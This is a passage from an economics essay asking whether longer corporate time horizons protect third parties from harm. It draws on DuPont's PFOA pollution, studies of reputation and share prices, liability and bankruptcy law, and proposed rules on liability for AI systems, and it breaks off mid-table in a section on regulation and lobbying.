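The illustration probably understates the risk that DuPont would have to pay, because it gives the odds of only one sequence of events. Another lawyer or a whistleblower might have exposed DuPont. DuPont would also have paid something without the fourth event, which only made the penalty larger. It had already agreed to pay at least $107 million before anyone took a blood test for the study.

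There is better evidence that the managers had little to fear from regulators. In 1991 the EPA offered chemical companies a limited amnesty if they reported risks they had not disclosed. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

If the chance really was 6.25%, then at a discount rate of 9.8% DuPont expected to pay about $6 million, $9 million less than the cost of the incinerator. Counting only about 2.5 cents of every dollar of harm to its neighbors would have closed that gap.

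### How far to trust the sum

One reason the incinerator was a worse deal for DuPont than it looks is that it would have treated only the exhaust from the plant's dryers. Schmid's charts list 16,000 pounds of PFOA a year going into the air and another 16,000 into the water. (DuPont had a separate plan for the river, where Raines (1983), in *C-8 Environmental Status*, expected a substitute chemical to cut discharges drastically.) If the incinerator had prevented only half of the harm and half of the sanctions, the break-even probability would double, to about 31% at a rate of 9.8% and 20% at 6%. The incinerator would still have been worthwhile for society, because it would have prevented $185 million of harm for $15 million.

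DuPont also couldn't undo what it had already emitted. Its managers recognized this and treated only the liability they would add from then on as relevant, since they were "already liable for the past 32 years." But Shapira and Zingales count every later sanction as if the incinerator could have prevented it.

Shapira and Zingales may also have counted some of the money twice. They count $107 million plus about $350 million for the class action, but BuildingGreen's *DuPont Reaches Class-Action Settlement* puts the total at $343 million at most, including $235 million for medical monitoring that DuPont would have to fund only if the study found a link to disease. With the lower total, the break-even probability is about 19% at a discount rate of 9.8% and between 11% and 12% at 6%.

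All three corrections make polluting look more profitable. But the calculation also leaves out DuPont's lost reputation and everything its successors have paid since 2017, which would make polluting look less profitable.

The argument is weakest on what the managers believed. Shapira and Zingales assume that the managers foresaw the sanctions correctly, and cite an internal description of PFOA as the company's "number one legal issue." But they date the remark to the 1980s in one place and to the early 1990s in another. If the later date is right, we know less about what the managers expected in 1984. They may have barely considered a penalty on this scale, or may have thought the water was safe.

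The DuPont case is also only one case, and we know about it because the company got caught, so it is a poor guide to how often companies pollute for profit. It probably also makes detection look more likely than it is, since we wouldn't have the internal documents of a company that never got caught.

### Why lawsuits, regulators and publicity all failed

Courts, regulators and the press can make up for one another's flaws only if they fail for different reasons. In DuPont's case, all three needed information that only DuPont and 3M had.

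DuPont contributed to the 33-year delay between the meeting and the largest settlement by limiting what people knew about PFOA, since they couldn't sue over a chemical they had never heard of. When its scientists asked in 1991 for money to study PFOA's effects, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued." In 1994 the company numbered the copies of a memo about those effects and had the recipients return them for shredding.

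Shapira and Zingales warn that a larger penalty gives a company more reason to hide the evidence. A lower discount rate should have the same effect, because it makes future penalties count for more. This complicates the case for a longer horizon. If DuPont had planned further ahead, it would have had more reason to buy an incinerator, but also more reason to destroy the memo, which would have cost less.

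Regulators had little evidence to act on. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont helped to shape, exempted chemicals already in use unless EPA had evidence of a substantial risk, and usually only the manufacturer had such evidence. DuPont reported PFOA under several names, and when it found more in the local water than its own limit of 1 part per billion, it raised the limit to 150. The crucial documents came from Bilott, and EPA received them in March 2001 (EPA, 2005).

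When the agency did act, it won what EPA (2005) described as its largest administrative penalty under any environmental law. The full $16.5 million, including $6.25 million for environmental projects, equaled one or two months of the profit that managers had wanted to protect in 1984.

Bad publicity came too late to worry the people responsible. National newspapers and broadcasters began covering the pollution in about 2003, by which time 19 of the 29 people on DuPont's 1984 board had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no coverage that connected the other ten to the pollution, and none that named the business executives who appear in the internal documents. Local journalists might have found the story earlier, but DuPont was the biggest employer in town and a major advertiser, and the victims who approached them said none would cover it.

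Once Bilott had the documents, each safeguard began to make the others more effective. Reporters could quote the court papers without fear of a libel suit, their stories got the EPA involved, and the EPA's involvement led to more coverage and more lawsuits. By then DuPont had been emitting PFOA for about half a century.

### What DuPont's successors have paid since

DuPont has since split up, and its successors are still paying for this family of chemicals. In August 2025 they agreed to a settlement with New Jersey that ABC News (2025) valued at $2 billion. It includes $875 million in damages over 25 years and a $1.2 billion fund for cleanup. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a federal judge approved it a year later, along with a smaller settlement with 3M. Bilott was on the state's legal team, according to Taft's *Federal Judge Approves $2.5B in New Jersey PFAS Settlements*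 (2026). DuPont's successors may have to pay more, because that same month an appeals court upheld EPA's decision to list PFOA as a hazardous substance. Frantz Ward's *D.C. Circuit Upholds PFAS Superfund Designations, Raising Liability Considerations for Manufacturers* (2026) describes the ruling as significant for companies that have used PFOA.

The New Jersey money is for other plants and partly for other pollutants, so DuPont would have owed it even with an incinerator in West Virginia. But if the managers in 1984 had expected a bill of the same size for their own plant, payable all at once in 2026, it would have raised the sanctions they faced. At a discount rate of 9.8%, it would have added only $39 million and lowered the break-even probability from 16% to 11%. At 6%, it would have added $173 million and lowered the probability from 10% to just under 6%. With a 6.25% chance of having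 to pay, a patient DuPont using the 6% rate would then have bought the incinerator, by a narrow margin, but one using 9.8% would not.

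## Does reputation make a patient company protect outsiders as well as customers?

Someone who buys bad bottled water can punish the company by switching brands the next day. The people who had DuPont's PFOA in their tap water couldn't do that, because DuPont wasn't selling them the water.

A company has a good reputation when people expect it to treat them well and are therefore willing to buy from it, work for it or invest in it on good terms. These people are its trading partners, and the reputation is worth the profit the company expects from dealing with them in future. Third parties are people the company can harm without dealing with them, such as those who live downwind of its factory.

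Suppose a company can make a one-time gain of 20 by cheating a group of customers who bring it a profit of 1 a year and will leave for good if they find out. A profit of 1 a year forever is worth 10 today at a discount rate of 10%, and 50 at 2%. So an impatient company that uses the 10% rate would cheat them, while a patient one that uses the 2% rate would not. Even if the customers had only a 50% chance of finding out, the patient company would stay honest, because its expected loss of 25 would exceed the gain of 20.

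Suppose the 20 comes from dumping waste on third parties. They have no business to withdraw, so the loss of future dealings is zero at both 10% and 2%. A patient company should therefore treat its trading partners better than an impatient one does, but it has no such reason to treat third parties better unless its trading partners punish it on their behalf.

### What Google learned about annoying its users

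Google's search engine earns money when people click on ads. Showing more ads brings in more money in the short term, but people who keep seeing useless ads may learn to ignore all ads, which Google's researchers call ads blindness.

This learning is hard to measure, because people who see more ads will click differently straight away, whether or not they have learned anything. To separate the two effects at Google, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, gave one random group of users changed ads, usually for about three months. They then showed the same ads to that group and to a group that had seen the usual ads. Any difference in clicking that remained had to come from what the users had seen before.

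To avoid waiting months for a result, Hohnhold and O'Brien also showed the changed version to a new random group of users each day and compared them with users who had been seeing it for weeks. Both groups saw the same version that day, so they differed only in what they had seen before. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. The main cause was the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked on (*Focus on the Long-Term*, 2015).

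Google used these results. In 2011 it changed the auction that decides which ads appear, giving more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business.

Google's case turned out as supporters of the win-win view hope, but it is better evidence for the value of forecasting than for the value of patience. Google seems to have wanted long-run profit all along, and its experiments showed that fewer ads would increase it. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants all agreed that platforms already put long-term business results first. However, a typical test lasts between three days and three months,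 too short to measure those results.

### How often does a longer test change the decision?

The workshop's participants thought changes rarely help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Participants also thought published research makes reversals look more common than they are, because reversals make more interesting papers. But companies tend to stop tests early when the results look very good or very bad, so nobody learns what the long-run results of those tests would have been.

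The exceptions often involve quality, where a longer view should help users most. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the rules that push down clickbait and similar material. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, viewing time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of the comparison group.

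In a test that lasted more than a year, Facebook sent some users only the notifications it judged relevant to them. Sigerson and colleagues report that these users at first spent less time on Facebook than the comparison group, but spent more after a year.

Meta (2022), which owns Facebook and Instagram, described a related change to Instagram's daily digest, a notification that lists new stories. Its engineers randomly dropped half of these notifications and trained a model to predict how much each one raised the chance that a user would be active. They then stopped sending those it predicted would make little difference. Instagram sent substantially fewer digests, and engagement did not decline.

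But the users who got fewer notifications from Instagram were mostly those who would have opened the app anyway. A notification adds activity when a user would otherwise have left the phone alone that evening, so the model would keep sending it. The test counts activity as success and doesn't measure whether users were better off, which matters a good deal for Meta's teenage users.

If users don't mind something a company does to them, reputation gives it no reason to stop. Since 2013, Facebook has kept ads out of the newsfeeds of a random 0.5% of its users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) offered 53,083 people in 13 countries money to leave Facebook for a month. The typical user who saw ads wanted $31.04, and the typical user who didn't wanted $31.95, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. (Four of the seven authors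 work at Meta, and a fifth did at the time.) An article from Stanford's business school reports that people who saw fewer prominent ads on a search engine used it less. Together with Google's results, these findings suggest that a patient company will remove bad ads, but not necessarily ads in general.

All of these experiments measure the behavior of users. Hohnhold and colleagues mention that such tests aren't suited to measuring effects on advertisers or publishers, even though both do business with Google. Someone who never used the platform but was harmed because of something a user read online would not appear in the results, however long the test ran.

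### How a share price separates reputation from the fine

Researchers use event studies to test whether companies lose reputation when they harm third parties. These studies measure how a company's share price moves when bad news comes out. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years, so if investors think customers will leave, the company's market value should fall by more than the fine.

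Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied British companies that regulators punished between 2001 and 2011. They used the previous 260 trading days to work out how each company's shares usually moved with the market, and so what return to expect over the three days around the announcement. The abnormal return was the difference between the actual return and the expected one. They subtracted the fine and any compensation the company had to pay from the abnormal loss in share value, and treated the rest as lost reputation.

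Britain suited this study because its regulators announced nothing until they had settled the penalty. In the United States, news of an investigation can leak out over years, so researchers have to guess how much of a fall in the share price reflects fines that investors expect. Armour and colleagues also dropped cases where the news had leaked or something else had happened to the company at the same time, which left 40 cases.

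These are the averages, as a percentage of each company's market value:

| | Abnormal share price change | Fine | Compensation | Change left after subtracting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 cases | −1.68 | 0.15 | 0.12 | −1.41 |
| 26 cases harming customers or investors | −2.62 | 0.13 | 0.18 | −2.31 |
| 14 cases harming third parties | +0.24 | 0.19 | 0 | +0.43 |

Armour and colleagues say that reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines. That figure is an average over all 40 cases, and it matches the table only if compensation is left out. Reputational losses were about five times fines and compensation combined across all 40 cases, and over seven times where the victims were customers or investors. Where the victims were third parties, there was no sign of a reputational loss.

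Armour and colleagues found no larger fall in share price for practices that clearly made money, such as selling people unsuitable financial products, than for failures such as not protecting customers' data. This suggests that investors were not simply pricing in the profits a company would lose by stopping the misconduct.

The result for third parties is less certain. With only 14 cases, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so a moderate loss could have gone undetected. Most of the cases were also failures to report transactions properly or to follow rules against money laundering, and customers might care more about offences that cause physical harm, such as poisoning water.

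### Do polluters lose more than the fine?

Pollution is a better test of whether reputation protects outsiders. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, also found that when a company broke environmental law, its shareholders lost about as much as the legal penalties. According to the asset manager Mirova's summary of the research, which has the same title, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and the first report of an allegation cut the share price by 1.69% on average.

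The researchers knew the penalty for 148 of the violations. The average fine or damage award was $13.2 million, and the average bill for cleaning up or complying with the law was $93.6 million. Together these came to 2.26% of the company's market value, but its shares lost only 0.62%, so subtracting the penalties from the loss leaves nothing to attribute to reputation. When the researchers excluded cases that first became public at settlement, about a fifth of the share price loss appeared to be lost reputation, but that fifth was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In earlier work, the same researchers attributed over 90% of the loss to reputation for companies that committed fraud, whose victims are often trading partners.

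The violations happened before social media and before many investors cared about sustainability. But Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with more recent data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to what the companies were worth.

The British averages imply that F, the company's total loss in the decision rule, is more than eight times the legal bill when the victims are customers or investors, and about equal to it when they are third parties. Armour and colleagues conclude in VoxEU's *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets* that fines should be much larger for harm to third parties, since reputation adds nothing to the company's loss in those cases.

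A longer horizon wouldn't fill this gap by itself. Share prices already include profits expected many years ahead, so if investors expected a polluter to lose customers gradually over the next decade, its share price should fall somewhat on the day of the news. Investors may discount later losses too steeply or fail to foresee them, in which case the fall would understate the loss. But a patient company can only give more weight to losses it expects, and these studies found little sign of any beyond the legal ones.

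### Can customers punish a company on other people's behalf?

Supporters of the win-win view reply that a company's trading partners often care about outsiders and can penalize the company for harming them. Shoppers can boycott a polluter, graduates can refuse to work for it, and lenders can charge it more.

A boycott deters a patient company much more if customers stay away for a long time. Suppose a factory saves 1 a year by not filtering its smoke, and after ten years a newspaper finds out. Some customers leave, which reduces the company's profit by 1 a year. If the company is patient and has a discount rate of 2%, the ten years of savings are worth about 9 today. If the customers never come back, the lost profit is worth about 41 today, so the company buys the filter. If they come back after two years, the loss is worth only 1.6, and it doesn't buy the filter. A less patient company,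 with a discount rate of 10%, doesn't buy the filter in either case.

Some newer research finds that companies lose value after environmental and social scandals. Mirova summarizes a study by Ahmed Elamer and Mounia Boulhaga of 536 European companies between 2012 and 2021, in which those with more controversies were worth less. The asset manager DPAM cites a 2024 study by Petkevich and colleagues that found higher borrowing costs after such controversies, and says the effect is long-lived. These findings are a reason to doubt that only the law matters, but investors and lenders also worry about fines and cleanup bills, and a fall in a company's value includes those. DPAM also cites Bank of America research on 57 scandals, but the bank chose cases where the share price had moved by more than 10% on the day, so they don't show what an ordinary scandal costs.

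Better evidence for the reply comes from *Rhetoric, Reality, and Reputation* (2019), a study of environmental lawsuits in American federal courts. Companies with better reputations for social responsibility lost more value when sued, as we would expect if some of their customers and investors had chosen them for being clean. It also means that a company without such a reputation has less to lose from a lawsuit. In the same study, companies that lobbied on environmental issues lost less, which suggests that investors' fears were at least partly about the law.

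A company is most likely to lose business over harm to outsiders when the harm also gives customers a reason to worry about themselves. Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in 2015, after news broke that it had fitted diesel cars with software to cheat emissions tests. The exhaust harmed anyone who breathed it, but Volkswagen had also deceived the people who bought the cars, and it faced large fines. Someone who buys a non-stick pan has no similar reason to feel cheated by a chemical leak at a distant plant.

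For a boycott to work, customers also need to know which company did the harm and have something else to buy. A supermarket brand is easier to boycott than a company that sells an ingredient to other manufacturers, because shoppers can recognize the brand and avoid it. If a whole industry pollutes in the same way, customers can't punish the pollution by switching to a competitor.

### When managers expect to be gone first

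A company's reputation stays with the company when a manager leaves, so managers may not expect to suffer from damage to it, even when the company has a great deal to lose. By the time national newspapers covered DuPont's pollution, most of its 1984 board had retired or died.

Suppose a manager has a 10% chance of leaving each year and cares only about what happens while she is there. Her chance of still being there in twenty years is about 12%. Even if she discounts the future at only 2%, a loss of 100 in twenty years counts for about 8 in her decision today, the same as it would for an owner with a discount rate of about 13%.

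Google's managers had no such problem, because users began to ignore bad ads within weeks. The British companies that missold mortgage endowments are closer to DuPont, because much of the harm took years to show. These policies were investments meant to grow enough to pay off a mortgage, often decades later, so a buyer could go years without knowing that the policy was unsuitable. In 2002 regulators fined one seller, Abbey Life, £1 million, and the compensation came to £140 million. The victims were Abbey Life's own customers, whom reputation is supposed to protect.

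Roe's remedy is to pay executives in stock that they must hold for many years. This would help in a case like Abbey Life's, because the share price is likely to fall when customers find out. If the victims are third parties, the price will probably fall only by about as much as investors expect the company to pay in fines, damages and cleanup.

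## Does the threat of lawsuits bring distant harm into today's decisions?

Someone who lives downwind of a factory and buys nothing from it can't take her business elsewhere, but she may be able to sue. A lawsuit often comes decades after the harm, but a company that expects one has a reason to prevent the harm now, and a patient company has a stronger reason.

### If victims always collected

Suppose courts made a company pay for all the harm it did, every time. In the decision rule, the probability of paying would be 1 and the penalty F would equal the harm H. The company's test for preventing a harm could then differ from society's only in the discount rate, as Greenfield and Partnoy argue, and a company that used society's rate would make the same choices as society. In this case the popular diagnosis would be right, since impatience would be the only cause of a company's harmful choices.

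In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) models a company that chooses how much to spend on care, x, where more care lowers the probability of an accident, a(x). If an accident causes harm H, the best level of care for society is the one that minimizes x + a(x)H, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that has to pay H after every accident faces the same total, so it chooses the same level of care. It adds precautions until another dollar spent on them would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm.

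This rule, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, is called strict liability. Courts reserve it mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. More often a company pays only if it was negligent, meaning it took less care than it should have. A careful company then pays nothing for the accidents that happen anyway, so it does too much of whatever causes them. If a carefully run chemical plant still does $5 of expected harm per ton, its neighbors bear that harm under negligence. Strict liability would add $5 to the plant's cost per ton, so it would make fewer tons.

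Liability matters less when the victims are customers. In Shavell's model, customers who know how risky each company's product is will pay less for the dangerous ones, so companies take the right amount of care even without liability. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) conclude in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that the case for letting customers sue is weak for a wide range of products. Neighbors need lawsuits more because they can't influence a company by paying less for its product.

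### Harm that nobody traces to the company

A victim has to show that the company caused her illness, and courts traditionally require a probability above 50%. If 100 people in a town would get a certain cancer anyway and a factory's pollution adds another 40 cases, nobody can tell which 40 the factory caused. For each of the 140 patients, the chance that the factory is to blame is 40 in 140, or about 29%, so all of them lose in court and the factory pays nothing. If the pollution added 150 cases, the chance would be 60%, and the factory would owe damages to all 250 patients. A company with good epidemiologists could work out that it is safe from liability as long as its pollution doesn't quite double the background rate.

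Courts have sometimes made companies pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm instead. The factory would then pay each of the 140 patients 29% of her loss, which adds up to the cost of the 40 cancers it caused. But the court needs a good estimate of how many cases the pollution adds, and in a case like DuPont's the company holds most of the evidence.

Other victims never sue, because they don't know what made them ill or because a lawsuit costs more than they could win. The standard remedy in economics is to make the company pay more when someone does win. If a company that causes harm H has probability q of paying for it, damages of H/q make its expected payment equal to H. With a 10% chance of paying, for example, damages should be ten times the harm.

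Courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the company had a significant chance of escaping liability. By this rule, a company that dumps toxic waste at night should pay punitive damages, but one that causes harm openly generally should not.

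The multiplier changes what patience can achieve. In the running example, a company can prevent a harm of 100 in twenty years, and has a 30% chance of paying a penalty of 40. Multiplied damages would be 100/0.3, or about 333. Here is what the company expects to pay, in today's money:

| | At 10% | At 2% | At 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of paying 40 | 1.8 | 8.1 | 12 |
| 30% chance of paying 333 | 14.9 | 67.3 | 100 |

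If prevention costs 20, no company pays for it under the old penalty, however patient it is. Under the new penalty, the patient company prevents the harm, but the impatient one still doesn't. Planning further ahead therefore does much more to prevent harm once the law makes the future penalty large enough.

American courts can't always award that much. If DuPont's managers had a 6.25% chance of having to pay, the award would need to be sixteen times the harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, though it has accepted that a higher ratio may be justified when an injury is hard to detect. Polinsky and Shavell add that courts consider how reprehensible the company was and how rich it is, but that damages meant to deter should depend on how likely the company was to escape liability.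 They also doubt that punitive damages do much to punish a corporation's guilty employees, since shareholders and customers often end up paying.

### When the deadline passes first

Roe's point about legal deadlines is strongest when the deadline runs from the sale of a product. In 1994 the United States exempted makers of small aircraft from product liability claims once a plane is 18 years old. In the decision rule, p is zero for any crash after that, so the expected liability is zero however low the discount rate.

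There is an argument for this particular deadline. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, point out that aircraft owners have a lot of control over whether they crash, and that being able to sue the manufacturer weakens their incentive to invest in safety. Someone drinking contaminated tap water has very little control over whether it harms them, and may not be ill yet when the deadline passes.

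### Harm that is larger than the company

A lawsuit can't take more from a company than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000 who could do $100,000 of harm. A bill for $100,000 is no worse for him than a bill for $30,000, so he takes care as if the harm were $30,000. Economists call such a person or company judgment-proof. Shavell also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that could cause billions of dollars in losses with a nuclear plant. It may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on running it safely.

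A company's assets limit F, however patient the company is. A company with assets of 10 that is certain to be sued over a harm of 100 counts at most 10 of that harm, even if its discount rate is zero.

Negligence reduces this problem somewhat more than strict liability does. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and cuts the chance of an accident from 20% to 5%. The accident would do 100 of harm, so the precaution prevents 15 of expected harm and is worth taking. A company with assets of 60 can lose at most 60, so under strict liability the precaution saves it only 15% of 60, or 9, and it doesn't take it. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees the company from liability, which saves it 20% of 60, or 12, so it does take it. A company with assets of 40 wouldn't take the precaution under either rule.

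Insurance could bring a distant harm into today's accounts, because even an impatient company would notice a premium it pays every year. But a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. If the man with $30,000 insured himself for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium would cover losses he would never have had to pay.

Governments can make insurance compulsory. Shavell expects this to work well if insurers can see how careful a company is and charge accordingly, but to make companies less careful if insurers can't. A utility with $200 million of its own and a compulsory policy for $1 billion might skip inspections that it would have carried out if its own money were at risk. Governments can also require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may shut out companies that ought to operate.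 For example, an accident at a chemical plant might cause several million dollars of damage but be so unlikely that the expected harm is only $100,000. An owner who could easily pay $100,000 might not have the several million needed to meet the requirement.

### Planning to avoid the bill

So far we have assumed that the company's assets are fixed. In practice, a company that foresees a lawsuit can leave less for victims to collect, and the longer the harm takes to appear, the more time the company has to do this.

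*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) studies hazards that cause disease long after people are exposed. Companies have reason to avoid paying the damages because they are large, and the delay gives them many ways to do it. In the paper's main example, a company hands a dangerous job over to a small, separate firm. By the time the workers fall ill, that firm may have little money or may have closed.

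Ringleb and Wiggins studied small firms entering American industries between 1967 and 1980, when changes to liability rules had made hazardous work more of a legal risk. They link those changes to substantial changes in how many small corporations entered risky sectors. Small firms start up for many reasons, so this is only suggestive evidence about motive.

Later research on pollution is more favorable to liability. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares accidental releases across states and years with and without strict liability for polluters. Strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe, at least once the analysis accounted for the possibility that a state's pollution record influenced its choice of law. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, but their numbers did not necessarily grow. On this evidence, the threat of having to pay damages reduces harm overall,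 even if some of the risk moves to firms that can't pay.

The clearest evidence comes from the Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). The federal Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, sometimes long after the sites have closed. Before the ruling, appeals courts in some parts of the country had made a parent company pay for an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent had been able to control the subsidiary. The Court held that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself.

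In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) compared plants in regions where parent companies gained liability protection with plants in regions where courts had already been lenient. Their data cover 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each. To keep the comparison close, they compared plants with the same parent and plants using the same chemicals.

In the five years after the ruling, plants owned by the newly protected parent companies put 5–9% more toxic chemicals into the ground, for example in landfills. They also did 15–17% less pollution control of the kind that involves changing equipment or processes. Output and employment hardly changed, so the plants were polluting more to make the same amount. Investors seem to have recognized the ruling's value to these companies, since shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the time the Court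 heard the case.

These companies took the distant future into account. A Superfund cleanup costs $43 million on average and can take decades, and managers adjusted their spending soon after learning that somebody else might pay for it. The effect was concentrated in financially weaker subsidiaries, where the parent's protection was most likely to matter, and among parents that were near distress or already had environmental liabilities. Some of those parents may simply have needed the cash.

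Companies can also add layers of corporate hierarchy between the parent and the plant. The Strategic Management Society describes a study in which each extra layer was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This is only a correlation, and a group with dirtier plants may have other reasons for a complicated structure.

### Bankruptcy and the Texas two-step

A company that can't pay its victims usually files for bankruptcy, but profitable companies can file too. Manville, long the largest supplier of asbestos, did so in 1982 while still profitable. A Cato Institute article from the time reports that it faced about 16,500 asbestos claims, with 500 more arriving every month. More recently, three chemical and mining companies filed for bankruptcy while facing Superfund claims of $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion each, and Akey and Appel note that the government recovered only a fraction of what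 it claimed.

A spin-off can have a similar effect without a bankruptcy. The parent puts a hazardous business, along with its old liabilities, into a new company and gives the shares to its own shareholders. If the new company cannot pay, the victims have to persuade a court to let them collect from the parent.

In a "Texas two-step," a company uses a Texas law that lets it divide itself in two and choose how to split its assets and liabilities. One half gets the business, and the other gets the lawsuits and a promise of some funding. The second half then files for bankruptcy, which halts the suits against it, and often those against the first half too, while the parties negotiate over a fund for the victims. Defenders say a fund pays people faster and more evenly than thousands of trials would. Critics answer that a solvent company gets the protection of bankruptcy without putting its own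 business under a court's supervision.

In 2021, Johnson & Johnson moved claims that its talcum powder caused cancer into a new company, which then filed for bankruptcy. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia dismissed the case in 2023 because the new company wasn't in financial distress, largely thanks to the parent's promise to fund it. A second attempt failed the same year, and in 2025 a judge in Houston rejected a third, worth about $9 billion. But Georgia-Pacific created a company called Bestwall in 2017 to hold its asbestos claims, and in 2025 the appeals court that covers North Carolina again let its bankruptcy continue. The federal courts disagree about how much financial trouble a company must be in to use bankruptcy this way, and a company that plans ahead can take that into account when it chooses where to file.

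### Who pays when an AI system does harm?

Tracing a harm to its cause is especially hard with AI, because a victim may not know why a system behaved as it did. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to address this. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

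The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, only that the product was defective and caused the damage, and a court can presume either one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The general deadline is ten years after the product went on sale, but people whose injuries are slow to appear have up to 25, which gives European companies a reason to look fifteen years further ahead for those injuries. The directive doesn't cover some harms that AI might do, such as purely financial losses.

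In the United States, families have begun to sue under existing law. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had a defective design and inadequate safeguards. Other families have since filed similar suits. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, so his parents have to prove the link between the product and the harm, like the cancer patients in the earlier example.

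No lawsuit could compensate people for a catastrophe that bankrupted the company responsible, or that left no courts to sue in. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, therefore proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse, courts should add punitive damages for the catastrophe the company risked.

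For example, suppose releasing a system carries a 1% chance of an accident costing $10 million and a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million, but the company can ignore nearly all of it because it could never pay $10 trillion. If the smaller accident happens, the court adds $1 billion to the damages. A 1% chance of paying $1 billion has an expected cost of $10 million, so the company now counts the full expected cost of the catastrophe before it releases the system.

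This depends on the two dangers having a common cause. If the company could cheaply prevent the small accident without reducing the risk of catastrophe, it would escape the punitive damages too. A jury would also have to put a number on a one-in-a-million event that has never happened. In this example, the punitive damages are a hundred times the compensation, far more than the Supreme Court normally allows, so American law would probably have to change first.

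### The case against heavier liability

A multiplier that is too large makes companies too careful. Suppose a court thinks a company had a 10% chance of paying and awards ten times the harm, when the real chance was 50%. A company expecting this will spend up to $5 to prevent $1 of harm, or give up a product that does more good than damage. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, found that even with correct probabilities, dividing the harm by the probability of punishment isn't right for every way of setting penalties, and that the best penalty is sometimes lower.

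Wrong verdicts have a similar effect. Shavell shows that when courts misjudge how careful a company was, the company tends to take more care than the standard requires, as a margin of safety. If companies have to pay for cancers that their pollution didn't cause, they may install controls that cost more than they are worth. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that unpredictable verdicts also discourage companies from entering a market or trying something new. A newer Cato Institute article adds that courts that are biased against unfamiliar risks may hold back new products that are safer overall than the old ones.

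Lawsuits are also expensive. Polinsky and Shavell report that for each dollar a product accident victim receives, legal expenses average more than a dollar. That expense is harder to justify in suits over ordinary products, where customers and regulators already give companies reasons to be careful, than in suits by people who never chose to deal with the company.

These costs would matter less if governments could prevent the same harm with rules. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that should decide between lawsuits and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. When a harm takes thirty years to appear, the company is less likely to be able to pay and victims are less likely to sue, which is a reason to regulate in advance. But the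 company often knows more than the regulator, as DuPont did, which is a reason to keep the threat of a lawsuit. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concludes that using both is generally better than relying on either alone.

In some situations, Schwartzstein and Shleifer would go further and protect a company from lawsuits entirely if it has complied with safety standards. That would spare careful companies from wrong verdicts, but it would also remove a company's legal reason to act on any danger it has foreseen and the regulator has missed.

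## Does foresight lead a company to prepare for regulation or to shape it?

Governments often argue about a rule for years before it takes effect. A company that expects a limit on its smoke in ten years can spend the time designing a cleaner factory. It can also try to block the limit, delay it, or win an exemption for factories like its own.

### Ten years' warning

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the government will introduce the limit in ten years, and that an unprepared company would then have to spend 100 on a rushed refit. The company can spend 10 today either on redesigning its factory, which would cut the later cost to 60, or on hiring lobbyists, which would cut the chance of the limit to 25%.

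Redesigning saves 40 if the limit takes effect, which is worth 20 on average. Lobbying has a 25% chance of avoiding a cost of 100, which is worth 25 on average. The table shows what these savings are worth today. It also includes a second case, in which lawmakers have already passed the limit, so it has a 90% chance of taking effect and lobbying can lower that only to 85%.

| | At 10% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|
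| Limit only proposed: redesign | 7.7 | 16.4 |
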